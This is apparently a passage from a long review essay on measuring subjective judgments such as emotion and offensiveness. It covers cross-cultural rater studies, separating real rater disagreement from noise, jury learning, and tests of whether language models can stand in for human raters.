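There is evidence both for and against the idea that faces reliably show emotion. Healthy adults correctly name about 80% of the faces in a standard set of photographs showing six emotions, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. But the people in these photographs are posing, and they usually know which emotion to convey. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* describes a harder test, in which actors responded to detailed scenarios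 instead of single words. Across 13 emotion categories, the actors' facial movements were even moderately reliable only for fear, happiness and surprise. Viewers also judged the same photographs differently once they had read the scenario.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyses 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they were shown, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one felt emotion from another. This is stronger evidence than posed photographs because it relates facial expressions to people's own experience.

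These findings are easier to reconcile than the theories. Even a loose link between faces and feelings will show up clearly across tens of thousands of videos. A manager reading a score for one employee needs a much tighter link, and the actors' photographs suggest that most emotions lack one. The law also limits some uses of emotion recognition, however accurate it is.

The theories still lead to different software. If basic emotion theory is right, developers can train on labelled faces, treat hidden feelings as the main source of error, and adjust for each country's rules about showing emotion. If emotions are constructed, more labelled faces will help little unless the software also has information about the situation. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a third option, appraisal theory, in which facial movements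 reflect how someone evaluates an event, and observers infer those evaluations before they name an emotion.

Researchers on Barrett's side of the debate suggest labelling what a face does, such as "wide-eyed", and leaving the emotion out. Montag, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research*, reply that a system with only those labels would learn about behaviour but never about emotion. They would have the people in the recordings label their own feelings, though they concede that some people have little insight into them. Even so, self-labelling addresses the right question if the software is meant to measure feelings. But if a company wants to know how its support agents come across to customers, the customers would be better raters.

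Adding the voice does not resolve disagreements over emotion labels. In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) ran three existing emotion classifiers on the same utterances, one using the transcript, one the voice and one the face. All three chose the same emotion for 4.18% of utterances, and all three differed for 54%. Larsen and colleagues conclude that single labels hide real ambiguity, and they favour continuous scales, such as how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. However, three classifiers picking at random from seven emotions would all agree about 2% of the time and all differ about 61% of the time. The results are so close to chance that the classifiers may simply have been unsuited to these recordings.

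### Offence in 21 countries

For offensive language, the reader's reaction matters more than the writer's feelings, so the choice of raters is critical. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Half of the comments were likely to divide raters, and many of the others mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

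*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, by the same team, reports average ratings by region on a scale starting at zero. The average was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Giving half of the participants a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them. A short definition also had little effect on the raters in Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech.

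Davani and colleagues compared their data with Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores comments for toxicity. Its scores correlated best with the majority ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries and worst with those from Oceania and East Asia. They suspect this is because the industry recruits many of its crowdworkers in the Global South. If so, an English-language website in New Zealand that uses the tool could be applying a stricter standard than its own users would, whereas complaints about Western bias would lead one to expect the opposite.

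People in different countries agree more about severe cases. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries and found that perceived severity rose in a similar, exponential pattern in all of them. According to the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023), people outside the United States considered online insults more harmful than Americans did, especially insults that damaged a family's reputation, but participants in every country rated sharing sexual photos without consent as highly harmful. A platform could therefore reasonably write one worldwide rule about such photos, but it needs raters who know how serious an insult to someone's family is locally.

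### Is country the right unit?

A country is a crude stand-in for a culture, and the D3CODE data partly support this objection. In Davani and colleagues' analysis, differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues, 2018) had earlier found more variation between individuals than between countries, using 18,125 ratings from crowdworkers in 50 countries.

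People from the same region did not agree much with one another either. Davani and colleagues found agreement coefficients of 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and the rest. Region made the most difference in sub-Saharan Africa, where the figures were 0.14 and 0.10. In the East Asian group, both were 0.09. Ratings from one person in each of the eight regions would therefore mostly reflect those individuals, not their regions.

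However, the variance figures describe single ratings, and developers usually average over many. Averaging shrinks the differences between individuals but leaves any shift that everyone in a country shares. With 11 raters from one country, the individual share falls from 39.5% of the original variance to about 3.6% (39.5 / 11), which equals the share for country and region combined. With several hundred raters from that country, almost all the remaining bias would be national. A country can therefore have a large influence on a dataset even though knowing a rater's country does little to predict their individual ratings.

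Averaging has the same effect in a study of values. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On their measure, average values differed by 0.354 between cultures and by 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture, such as age or ethnic groups. By that comparison, a team that recruited only young people in Seoul could misjudge South Korea almost as badly as if it had recruited in another country.

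The 2.9% figure may also be too low. All the D3CODE participants reported a high level of English and came through the same recruitment platform, which probably made them more alike than the general populations of their countries. The analysis appears to treat each country as having one overall tendency to rate high or low. If one comment offended people in Egypt and nobody in Brazil, and another did the reverse, the differences would largely cancel out.

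Some comments in the dataset did split the regions, including one that complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania rated it offensive, and majorities in the other four regions did not. This grouping is unexpected, and with as few as three raters per region, a single person could have reversed some of those majorities. Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. It seems unlikely that people in the mainly English-speaking regions understood less, so some ratings from other regions may have been guesses.

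Moral values might predict what people find offensive better than nationality does. Davani and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire on six moral concerns, including care, the concern with avoiding harm to others. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on a five-point scale. The country's average on care had no significant effect. The researchers see moral values as far more important than geography, but the effect of care is small, and most of the variation between individuals remains unexplained. Some developers respond to this variation by modelling raters in groups or individually.

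For now, country seems useful for recruiting raters but doesn't seem to predict their judgments well. Developers need raters from each place where they will use the software, chosen to vary in age, region and background, but they shouldn't assume that any one rater speaks for the place. They also need to decide whether to ask "does this offend you?" or "would this offend people here?" Yao and colleagues asked the same people both kinds of question and found that the answers were similar but not the same. Asking about the community efficiently collects well-known norms, but it can also bring in stereotypes and norms that people no longer believe in.

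### Where models match local raters

Models can do well in several languages when the question is narrow. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), three people labelled 2,700 tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish as positive or negative about the market. GPT-5's agreement with the majority label was 0.80, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 among the raters.

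GPT-5 looks better than the people here because it was compared with the majority of three raters, which is steadier than any one rater and so easier to match. Suppose the raters made independent errors at equal rates. A fourth, equally accurate person would then match the majority at about 0.75 if these figures are raw agreement, or 0.80 if they are kappas. GPT-5 therefore did roughly as well as one more human rater, which is still impressive across four languages. The task made agreement easier, since the raters had only two answers to choose from and were judging an opinion about prices, not a feeling.

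On the Nairobi messages, too, the best models came close to the human labels. The messages mix English, Swahili and Sheng, a local youth slang. Despite this mix, the two raters agreed on 6,121 of 6,197 messages after training and discussion. On those 6,121, GPT-4-32k and the much smaller Mistral-7B both reached an F1 of 0.90. The models agreed less well with one another, even though the raters had been unanimous on these messages. The closest pair had a kappa of 0.73, while GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral-7B had only 0.48.

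Ochieng and colleagues take this as a sign that models differ in "worldview", but the models may just have made mistakes on different messages. Most of the messages were apparently neutral, which lowers kappa for a given rate of agreement. A kappa of 0.48 could then mean that the two models gave the same label about 80% of the time, as they would if each mislabelled a different tenth of the messages. The choice of model would still matter, because two models with the same score would misjudge different young people.

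The models' accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of their explanations. Each model had to explain its labels, and human judges checked whether the explanations were faithful, coherent, clear and culturally appropriate. Mistral-7B tied for the best F1 but came last for explanations. The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite messages to reverse their sentiment. The two GPT-4 models labelled these almost perfectly, while four of the other five scored below 0.5, partly because they often failed to return a label. GPT-4 had an advantage, since it had written the messages and selected the best versions. It had also turned some of the slang into English or standard Swahili. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the rewrites 0.68 for naturalness, while GPT-4 rated them 0.97. Companies should therefore be wary of testing their software on local speech generated by a model.

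Models do much worse when readers from different cultures are likely to feel differently about the same scene. White lanterns, for instance, suggest mourning to many people in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive elsewhere. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such scenes in seven languages. For each language, at least five native speakers chose from 14 emotions, and the majority choice counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of text questions each of three models answered correctly, out of the 17 models tested.

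| Language | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62 | 58 | 54 |
| Arabic | 50 | 51 | 47 |
| Chinese | 48 | 43 | 40 |
| Hindi | 44 | 51 | 47 |
| Swahili | 38 | 46 | 50 |
| Spanish | 34 | 53 | 45 |
| Japanese | 30 | 36 | 43 |

Claude scored more than twice as high in English as in Japanese, and the models' ranking changed from one language to the next. Gemini had the best average across all seven languages, at 47%. Prompting in the local language did not reliably help. On questions with pictures, a smaller model called Gemma 3 matched Japanese speakers 30% of the time when prompted in Japanese and 44% when prompted in English.

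Dai and colleagues used models to find scenes whose predicted emotion varied between languages and discarded the rest. The benchmark therefore consists of hard cases, and these percentages don't measure performance on everyday text. A single native speaker choosing among 14 emotions would also often miss the majority answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. The gaps between languages are the more useful finding, because they show that an English test result cannot replace a Japanese one.

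*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models also did not match how people in the United States, Chile and Mexico understand the expression of social emotions.

Telling a model the local rule can help. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested models on etiquette from 75 countries with short stories, such as one about a dinner guest who finishes everything on the plate. In Egypt, according to the paper's source, it is better to leave a little. Given the country and a general value such as respect for the host, the best models judged fewer than 60% of the stories correctly. With the specific rule, the best result rose to almost 82%, while people scored over 95%. Those models are now very old, but the experiment separates not knowing a custom from failing to apply it. A written guideline can fix the first problem if its writer knows the custom.

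### Models in place of local people

Yao and colleagues tested whether a model could replace local raters by asking it to answer questions about values as a Japanese or Singaporean person would, then comparing its answers with those of their participants. Telling a model which culture or demographic group to imitate brought it closer to the real answers, but small random samples of real people were closer still. The simulated people were also too similar to one another. They tended to resemble adults under 45 more than older ones and, in Singapore, the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

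In nearly every culture, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community believed than to their own beliefs. A model imitating a local rater may therefore be reproducing the views people attribute to their community. That could be good enough for a first draft of an etiquette guideline, but it is a poor way to find out whether a particular message would upset its recipient.

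There is little direct evidence on whether models built in the region are better at judging local people's messages, but *REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) studied how models write about local subjects. It asked 19 models, in Russian, for their opinion of 500 people, places, events and groups from 12 post-Soviet countries. Two other models then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how positive it was, how emotionally intense it was, and how powerful it made the subject seem.

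The models differed little in how positive they were, with averages between 0.61 and 0.76. They differed more in intensity, from 0.34 for the Russian model YandexGPT to 0.58 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. Asked about the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia, YandexGPT wrote about the importance of earthquake safety, while Google's Gemma wrote about immeasurable suffering. Ordinary sentiment software would give both answers the same negative label.

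A model's origin did not predict its style. The researchers sorted the models into three groups by their scores and by how often they gave generic answers, and the four Russian models they discuss were spread across all three. YandexGPT, which gave generic answers 55% of the time, was in the same group as two versions of Alibaba's Qwen and a model from the French company Mistral. Chetvergov and colleagues suspect that how developers train a model to handle sensitive questions matters more than its origin. All the models were fairly small, so larger ones might behave differently.

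Fifteen people also scored 300 of the answers, so the scoring models can be checked against human scores. The models' average scores correlated well with the people's for positivity (0.85), but less well for intensity (0.57) and power (0.51). The people did not agree much with each other on intensity and power either (alphas of 0.28 and 0.21, compared with 0.53 for positivity). One answer, about Uzbeks living in Kazakhstan, was diplomatically phrased but ambivalent. The scoring models gave it 0.90 for positivity, while the human raters, who noticed the ambivalence, gave it 0.43.

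## Telling real disagreement from error, and modelling what remains

When six of ten raters call a remark an interruption and four do not, the split could have several causes. Some raters may have clicked without listening. The guideline may not specify whether finishing someone's sentence counts. The clip may start too late to include the chair asking people to jump in. Even a careful rater who hears the whole recording may find both answers fair. Or the raters may react differently, as Hilton's high- and low-intensity speakers did, and continue to do so however often they are asked.

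Developers can do a lot about the first three causes. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* calls such disagreement resolvable and distinguishes it from irreducible disagreement, which follows people's social identities. It pairs each resolvable cause with a repair, such as clearer categories, better recordings, a redesigned labelling task or, where a verifiable answer exists, more weight for accurate raters. The distinction is not sharp, and a single item can easily involve both kinds of disagreement.

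Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to catch. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters compare pairs of AI-written responses and included some identical pairs to see who noticed. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, a study of first impressions, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) asked people right after the task which characteristic they had been rating, and excluded dozens who could not say.

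Attentive raters also contradict themselves. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label someone reports and their true internal judgement, and lists fatigue and ambiguous instructions among its causes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, a good part of the apparent disagreement between raters may come from individual raters' inconsistency.

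### Splitting a rating into parts

One way to separate these causes is to write each rating as a sum:

rating = item + rater + (rater by item) + (group by item) + error

Suppose raters score clips for rudeness from 0 to 100, and the average over all clips is 50. The item term is how much ruder people in general find this clip than the average clip. The rater term is how harshly this person scores clips in general. The group-by-item term is how far the person's group departs from everyone else on this clip, and the rater-by-item term is how far the person departs from their own group on it. Error is whatever would change if the same person scored the clip again.

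Suppose one rater gives a clip 70. The clip averages 60 and this rater usually scores 5 points above other people, which leaves 5 points to explain. If the rater's group scored the clip 2 points higher than its usual level would suggest, 3 points remain. They could come from a lasting reaction to something in the clip or from a slip of the mouse. If each person rates the clip only once, we can't separate the two, because we observe only their sum.

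Asking raters to rate the same clips again a few weeks later can help separate real disagreement from error, because a lasting reaction will tend to come back and a slip will not. Half the average squared difference between first and second ratings, taken over many clips, gives the error variance. Subtracting that from the variance that the other terms leave unexplained gives the rater-by-item variance. Estimating the group term doesn't strictly require repeat ratings, since averaging several raters in each group will reveal it.

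Collecting more of other kinds of data cannot replace repeated ratings under the same conditions. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) separates 31 effects but cannot distinguish the most complex interaction from error, because it has only one rating for each combination of conditions.

Leaving sources of variance out of the analysis can lead to the wrong conclusion. Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, had four students grade answers that 299 people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about COVID-19. The question accounted for 34% of the variance in scores and the rater for 1%, which left 65% unexplained. They conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the task and not from individual raters.

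The 34% doesn't measure disagreement, because a hard question lowers everyone's scores even if the four raters agree on every answer. The 1% covers only how harsh each rater was overall. Any differences between raters over particular answers are part of the 65%, which also includes error and differences in how well people answered. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much the raters' own views affected the scores.

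In Lavan and Sutherland's first experiment, 30 to 32 German speakers rated each characteristic on a nine-point scale after hearing 84 voices say the first two words of a greeting. Each listener rated every voice twice. For gender, age and health, the ratings depended more on impressions that listeners shared than on individual ones. For trustworthiness, friendliness, competence, attractiveness and dominance, the two mattered about equally. Rudeness is probably more like trustworthiness than like age, so a designer measuring it should expect individual reactions to matter a good deal.

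Correlations allow a rougher version of the same calculation. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters rescored some of their images after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their earlier ones, while different raters' scores correlated at 0.67 across the dataset. If every change in a rater's scores was error, then roughly 67% of the variation was shared, 12% came from consistent differences between raters and 21% was error.

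### Two clips with the same score

Suppose two groups of ten raters, perhaps from two offices of one company, judge whether a clip contains an interruption, then judge it again a week later.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| First group saying "interruption" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Second group saying "interruption" | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Both groups pooled | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who change their answer | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

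Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous yes-or-no votes cannot distinguish cases like these. Score "interruption" as +1 and "not" as −1. The pooled votes reveal the average, which is 0 both times. They do not reveal what the researchers call persistent disagreement, written τ (tau), which is the variance between raters in the answers they would give on average if asked many times. Repeated ratings do reveal it, through a simple identity:

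(how often two different raters disagree) − (how often a rater disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2

In case A, two answers drawn at random differ half the time and no rater contradicts themselves, so τ is 1, its maximum. In case B, random answers also differ half the time, but raters contradict themselves just as often, as they would if they were tossing coins, so τ is 0.

Even in case A, where the groups average +0.6 and −0.6, the difference between them accounts for only 0.36 of the variance. The other 0.64 comes from the four people who consistently disagree with their own group. Someone who knew only a rater's group would predict their answer correctly 80% of the time.

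Case B needs a different remedy. The company should look for something to fix, such as a clip that is too short, an unclear guideline or inattentive raters. If people still waver after that, the software should report the clip as unclear, because a majority vote on it would be decided by chance.

In case A, hiring more raters would only make the 50% more precise. The company can report the two groups separately, choose whose judgement the score represents, or leave such clips unscored. It should first check the guideline, because a clearer one can sometimes resolve even stable disagreement. If one office takes "interruption" to mean any overlap and the other takes it to mean a hostile one, raters will answer consistently but the offices will keep disagreeing until the word is defined. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* gives the similar example of liberal and conservative raters who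 each apply a consistent standard to the tone of political content. The company can test for this by defining the term, having everyone judge again and seeing how much disagreement remains. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines produced much higher agreement, though partly by asking raters to set their own standards aside.

Most real data will fall between the two cases. If raters contradict each other on 30% of clips and themselves on 25%, only 5 of those 30 points reflect lasting differences. A team that measured only the disagreement between raters could easily model it as differences in perspective when most of it is noise.

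Twenty raters are also too few to diagnose one clip. If group made no difference and half of the 20 said "interruption", about 2% of clips would still show a split between the groups at least as lopsided as case A's. When 10 of 20 people change their answers, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Saravanan and colleagues give a formula for how much data guarantees the right diagnosis. With the thresholds from their simulation and 95% confidence, it requires about 9,000 pairs of repeated answers per item. The formula is very cautious, and their simulated tests used at most 64 pairs per item, but a team would still do better to estimate these quantities across a few hundred clips than to rely on them for any one clip.

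The identity assumes that only a rater's underlying view links their first and second answers. Raters who remember their first answer will look more stable than they are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* guards against this by leaving a substantial delay before repeating pairs and reversing the order of each pair. Its raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.69 for the form of the responses but only 0.45 for their meaning. When the same rater scored a pair again, the score changed by an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Much of the disagreement about meaning therefore seems to have been lasting, although scores would also change little if most pairs got similar scores.

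A change of mind can also be systematic rather than random error. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), Shvets reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one's function in the story. Months later, the expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels, because the same sequence of functions had shifted by one step.

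How a team picks the items to repeat also matters. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two raters who rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second scores agreed with each other (r = 0.68) more than either rater's agreed with their own first scores. The raters may have got better at the task. But the 250 included texts on which their first scores had been more than 50 points apart. For those texts, at least one of the first scores was probably unusual and likely to move back on rescoring. A random sample would avoid this problem.

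### When a rater accepts both answers

The raters in case B may have been paying close attention but found both "interruption" and "not an interruption" reasonable, and picked one because the form required it. Repeats alone cannot rule this out, since torn and careless raters both change their answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that raters also need an option to abstain.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (NeurIPS 2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues study what happens without such an option. They call an item indeterminate if a single rater could consider more than one answer correct, because context is missing or the definition is vague. They examine language models that companies now use as judges to score the output of other AI systems. Developers usually choose a judge by how well it matches human answers.

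Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot work out from forced choices which answers people consider reasonable, unless the instructions say what to do when torn. For example, 100 people might judge whether a comment is toxic. In one case, 50 consider only "yes" reasonable and 50 consider only "no" reasonable. In another, 35 accept only "yes", 35 accept only "no", and 30 accept both and split evenly when they have to choose. A two-button form records 50 votes for "yes" in both cases. If people can mark every answer they consider reasonable, "yes" gets 50 marks in the first case and 65 in the second. A platform that removes a comment when at least 60% of people consider "yes" reasonable would remove this one only in the second case.

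This can change which model looks best, because people and models may choose differently between two plausible readings. Suppose that people who see both a toxic and a harmless reading usually answer "not toxic", while one model that detects both usually answers "toxic". That model will look less accurate than a second model that misses the toxic reading and so matches the people's answers. But the first model is the better choice for a platform that wants to catch anything with a toxic reading.

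Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by the researchers' method. In an earlier version of the work, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxic comments by forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second to last. When they counted every acceptable answer, Mistral Small ranked first. These models are now old, but newer ones also have to break ties.

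The 31% depends on an assumption, because none of the human datasets recorded which other answers people would have accepted. The researchers could ask models both to choose one answer and to say which others they would accept, and the models differed widely. On one task, the chance of a model accepting the positive answer after giving the negative one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. For people, the researchers simulated values across the range they saw in models. When the simulated value was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the full spread of forced choices worked almost as well as their own method. A real project therefore has to measure how often its own raters would accept more than one answer to know how much it stands to lose.

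In the simulations, only about 100 items rated both by forced choice and by marking every acceptable answer were needed to correct the rest of a forced-choice dataset fairly well. Where possible, Guerdan and colleagues would simply add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. They acknowledge that marking every acceptable answer takes more effort, and their method does not cover continuous scales such as a score from 1 to 100. Forced choice can also make people seem more alike than they are. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that yes-or-no answers increased the share of variance that raters appeared to have in common.

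### Models that keep several readings

Once a team has removed the errors it can, it still has to decide what a model should learn from the disagreement that remains. Xu and Jurgens sort the options into three families. The oldest, which dates from 1979, assumes that every item has one hidden true label and estimates how often each rater gets it wrong. This works well for checking facts, but if many clips looked like case A, it would tend to estimate a high error rate for one of the two offices. The second family gives each rater a separate output on a shared network, so the model predicts how each rater would label a new item. The third represents each rater as a list of numbers learned from their past labels, which makes it practical to include thousands of people who each labelled only a few items.

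Developers who don't need to know who disagreed can train on soft labels, which are the proportions of raters who chose each label. A comment that two of three raters call sexist gets a target of two-thirds. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, compared soft labels, rater-level outputs and ordinary majority labels on 6,731 Arabic comments from YouTube. Each comment was in the Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan dialect, and three people who spoke that dialect natively judged whether it was sexist. The choice of method hardly changed scores against the majority label. Soft labels brought the fine-tuned models closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor rater-level outputs reliably identified which comments were contested.

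Part of the trouble may be that three votes are a poor measure of how contested a comment is. Three people drawn at random from a population evenly divided over a comment will all agree 25% of the time, and three drawn from a population divided 80 to 20 will split 48% of the time. A model could learn the population's views perfectly and still do badly at predicting which comments divided these three people.

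The majority-label scores also hid errors in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the fine-tuned models scored fairly similarly, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice about modesty as sexist, even when it was given the raters' own definition. The fine-tuned models missed implicit sexism and statements about how women ought to behave. This difference would matter in moderation, where wrongly flagged posts may be removed.

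Changing the scoring can also change which system ranks first. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets, where six raters labelled each tweet. The team that ranked highest when systems gave a single label came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored predicted distributions. A company that wants software to report how divided people are has to test directly how well it does that.

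Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how individual raters would vote, based on the text and each rater's past labels and demographics. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system combines the jurors' predicted votes into a verdict. This makes the choice of judges explicit, which a majority label does not. The method also needs a lot of personal information about raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists gender, race, education, political affiliation, age, parental status and religiosity, but many datasets identify raters only by an anonymous number.

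Belay and colleagues' own method needs only that number. It calculates how often each pair of raters agrees on the items they both labelled, groups those who tend to agree, and takes a majority label within each group. A model then learns to predict every group's label. For a sentiment dataset in Nigerian Pidgin, the method sorted eleven raters into groups of three, three and five. Modelling groups takes much less computation than modelling individuals, who may number in the thousands, and it works better for raters who labelled few items. In GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset discussed earlier, some people labelled as few as three comments and others as many as 4,800.

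Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, clustering outperformed both majority-label training and separate models of each rater. But Belay and colleagues scored all these methods against the majority label. Their result shows that information about minority views can help a model predict the majority's answer, but it doesn't show that the model represents those views well. The method also sets the number of groups to the smallest number of raters that any item had, so a dataset with three raters per item gets three groups even if its raters really fall into two groups, or ten.

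### What a group can and cannot predict

D3CODE showed that individuals vary more than the countries they belong to, and all methods that use demographics face the same difficulty with groups. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, cite an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar attributes explained only a limited part of the variation between raters, and another study in which adding demographic groups to a rater-level model brought no significant improvement. Other researchers have found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education in ratings of offensiveness and politeness. These findings are compatible, because a difference between groups can be real and still be too small to predict what one person will say.

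Whether raters' backgrounds explain their disagreement also depends on the task. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic raters. For less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographics do not consistently explain why raters disagree.

Richer personal information helps less than one might hope in predicting people's judgments. Henderson and colleagues studied 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge whether the poster behaved badly. To predict a commenter's verdict, the model received 5 to 30 statements the commenter had made elsewhere on the forum about their age, job, family or opinions. It was right between 66% and 71% of the time. About 70% of all verdicts favoured the poster, so always predicting that verdict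 would have been about as accurate.

Accuracy is a harsh measure of the model here, because it gives credit to a constant guess that never identifies anyone who blames the poster. The best version had an F1 of 62.6. If that is an average over the two verdicts, the constant guess would score about 41, so the model had learned something. The most accurate version used only five of a person's comments, chosen because they resembled the conflict in question, rather than a more varied sample of their disclosures. What someone has said about a similar situation seems to be more useful for predicting their verdict than a broad profile of who they are.

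Predicting the average reaction of a group is easier. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* presents a classifier trained on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults. It predicts which groups will view a new image more favourably, rather than giving the image a single score. When applied to protest photographs from an earlier study, it predicted that Republicans and conservatives would look more favourably on the images that the study's raters had scored as more violent. A researcher using only the violence scores would not know that they were also related to a political divide.

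The cheapest way to get a group's view is to ask a language model to answer as a member of the group, since no rater has to label anything. A developer might tell it to judge a clip as a retired teacher from Osaka would, collect several answers, and then do the same for other people. But such a prompt can supply at most the group-by-item part of the earlier sum, because it contains nothing about the individual. A model that imitated the first office in case A perfectly on average might answer "interruption" every time, which would match the judgments of eight people and omit those of the other two.

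Yao and colleagues' simulations of local people, discussed earlier, showed this kind of flattening. Persona prompts could still help the team draft a guideline or find clips that might divide people, and the team could then show those clips to actual raters. If the team tests whether the model can replace those raters, it should run the test separately for each group.

### Whose reading counts

Even when a company has correctly established that a clip is like case A, it has no score until someone chooses the makeup of the jury, and that choice in effect decides the case. If a fraction p of the jury comes from the first office and the rest from the second, the expected share saying "interruption" is 0.2 + 0.6p. A jury from the second office alone gives 20%, and one from the first gives 80%. If the first office employs 60% of the staff, a representative jury gives 56%, and the remark is recorded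 as an interruption.

Stability also doesn't show that a disagreement should count. Saravanan and colleagues are careful not to claim that all persistent disagreement deserves respect. The bias that Hilton's male listeners showed against women who interrupted would probably have turned up again a week later, and a good rater-level model would have learned it accurately. Variance calculations can't establish that this difference should not count while a difference in how people feel about friendly overlap should, so someone has to decide.

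The intended use of a measurement narrows the choice of whose judgement should set the standard. If a meeting tool privately tells people how their remarks came across, the colleagues who were in the room are the obvious judges. A platform enforcing a published rule needs people who will apply that rule even if they disagree with it. A researcher comparing communities can report the whole distribution of judgements without choosing among them. Performance appraisals are harder, because the person who was talked over, the person who spoke and the employer all have some claim to set the standard, and a single score can reflect only one of their standards or a compromise between them.

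Developers often make this choice while recruiting, before they train a model. Bazaid and Zubiaga at first accepted raters who lived in the right country. Some of them labelled comments very differently from the rest, so the team began to require that raters also be nationals born there. That makes sense for a dataset about how each community judges sexism, although immigrants and people who grew up abroad read the same comments. The final panel for each dialect had two men and one woman, all aged between 20 and 31, so if both men judged a comment about women harmless, that became the majority label.

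## Testing whether a model may replace human raters

Once a team has decided whose judgement a score should represent, it has to keep paying those people to rate, and a language model would be much cheaper. Before switching, the team can run a replacement test, which checks whether a panel that mixes people and a model would be about as good as a panel of people alone. The result applies to a whole task, such as labelling every overlap in a company's meetings, and doesn't determine which individual cases the model should pass to a person. A perceiver-dependent measure has no answer key, so "about as good" has to mean that the members of the mixed panel agree with one another about as well as the members of the human panel do.

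### Why accuracy against the majority cannot settle it

Developers usually compare a model's labels with the raters' majority and report the accuracy. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that nobody has established how high the accuracy needs to be. GPT-4o failed their test when it compared chatbot conversations, although it matched the majority on 68% of items, and passed when it labelled how two words were related, where it matched on only 38%. The raters who labelled the word pairs had 16 relations to choose from and agreed with each other only 33% of the time, so 38% was a respectable score.

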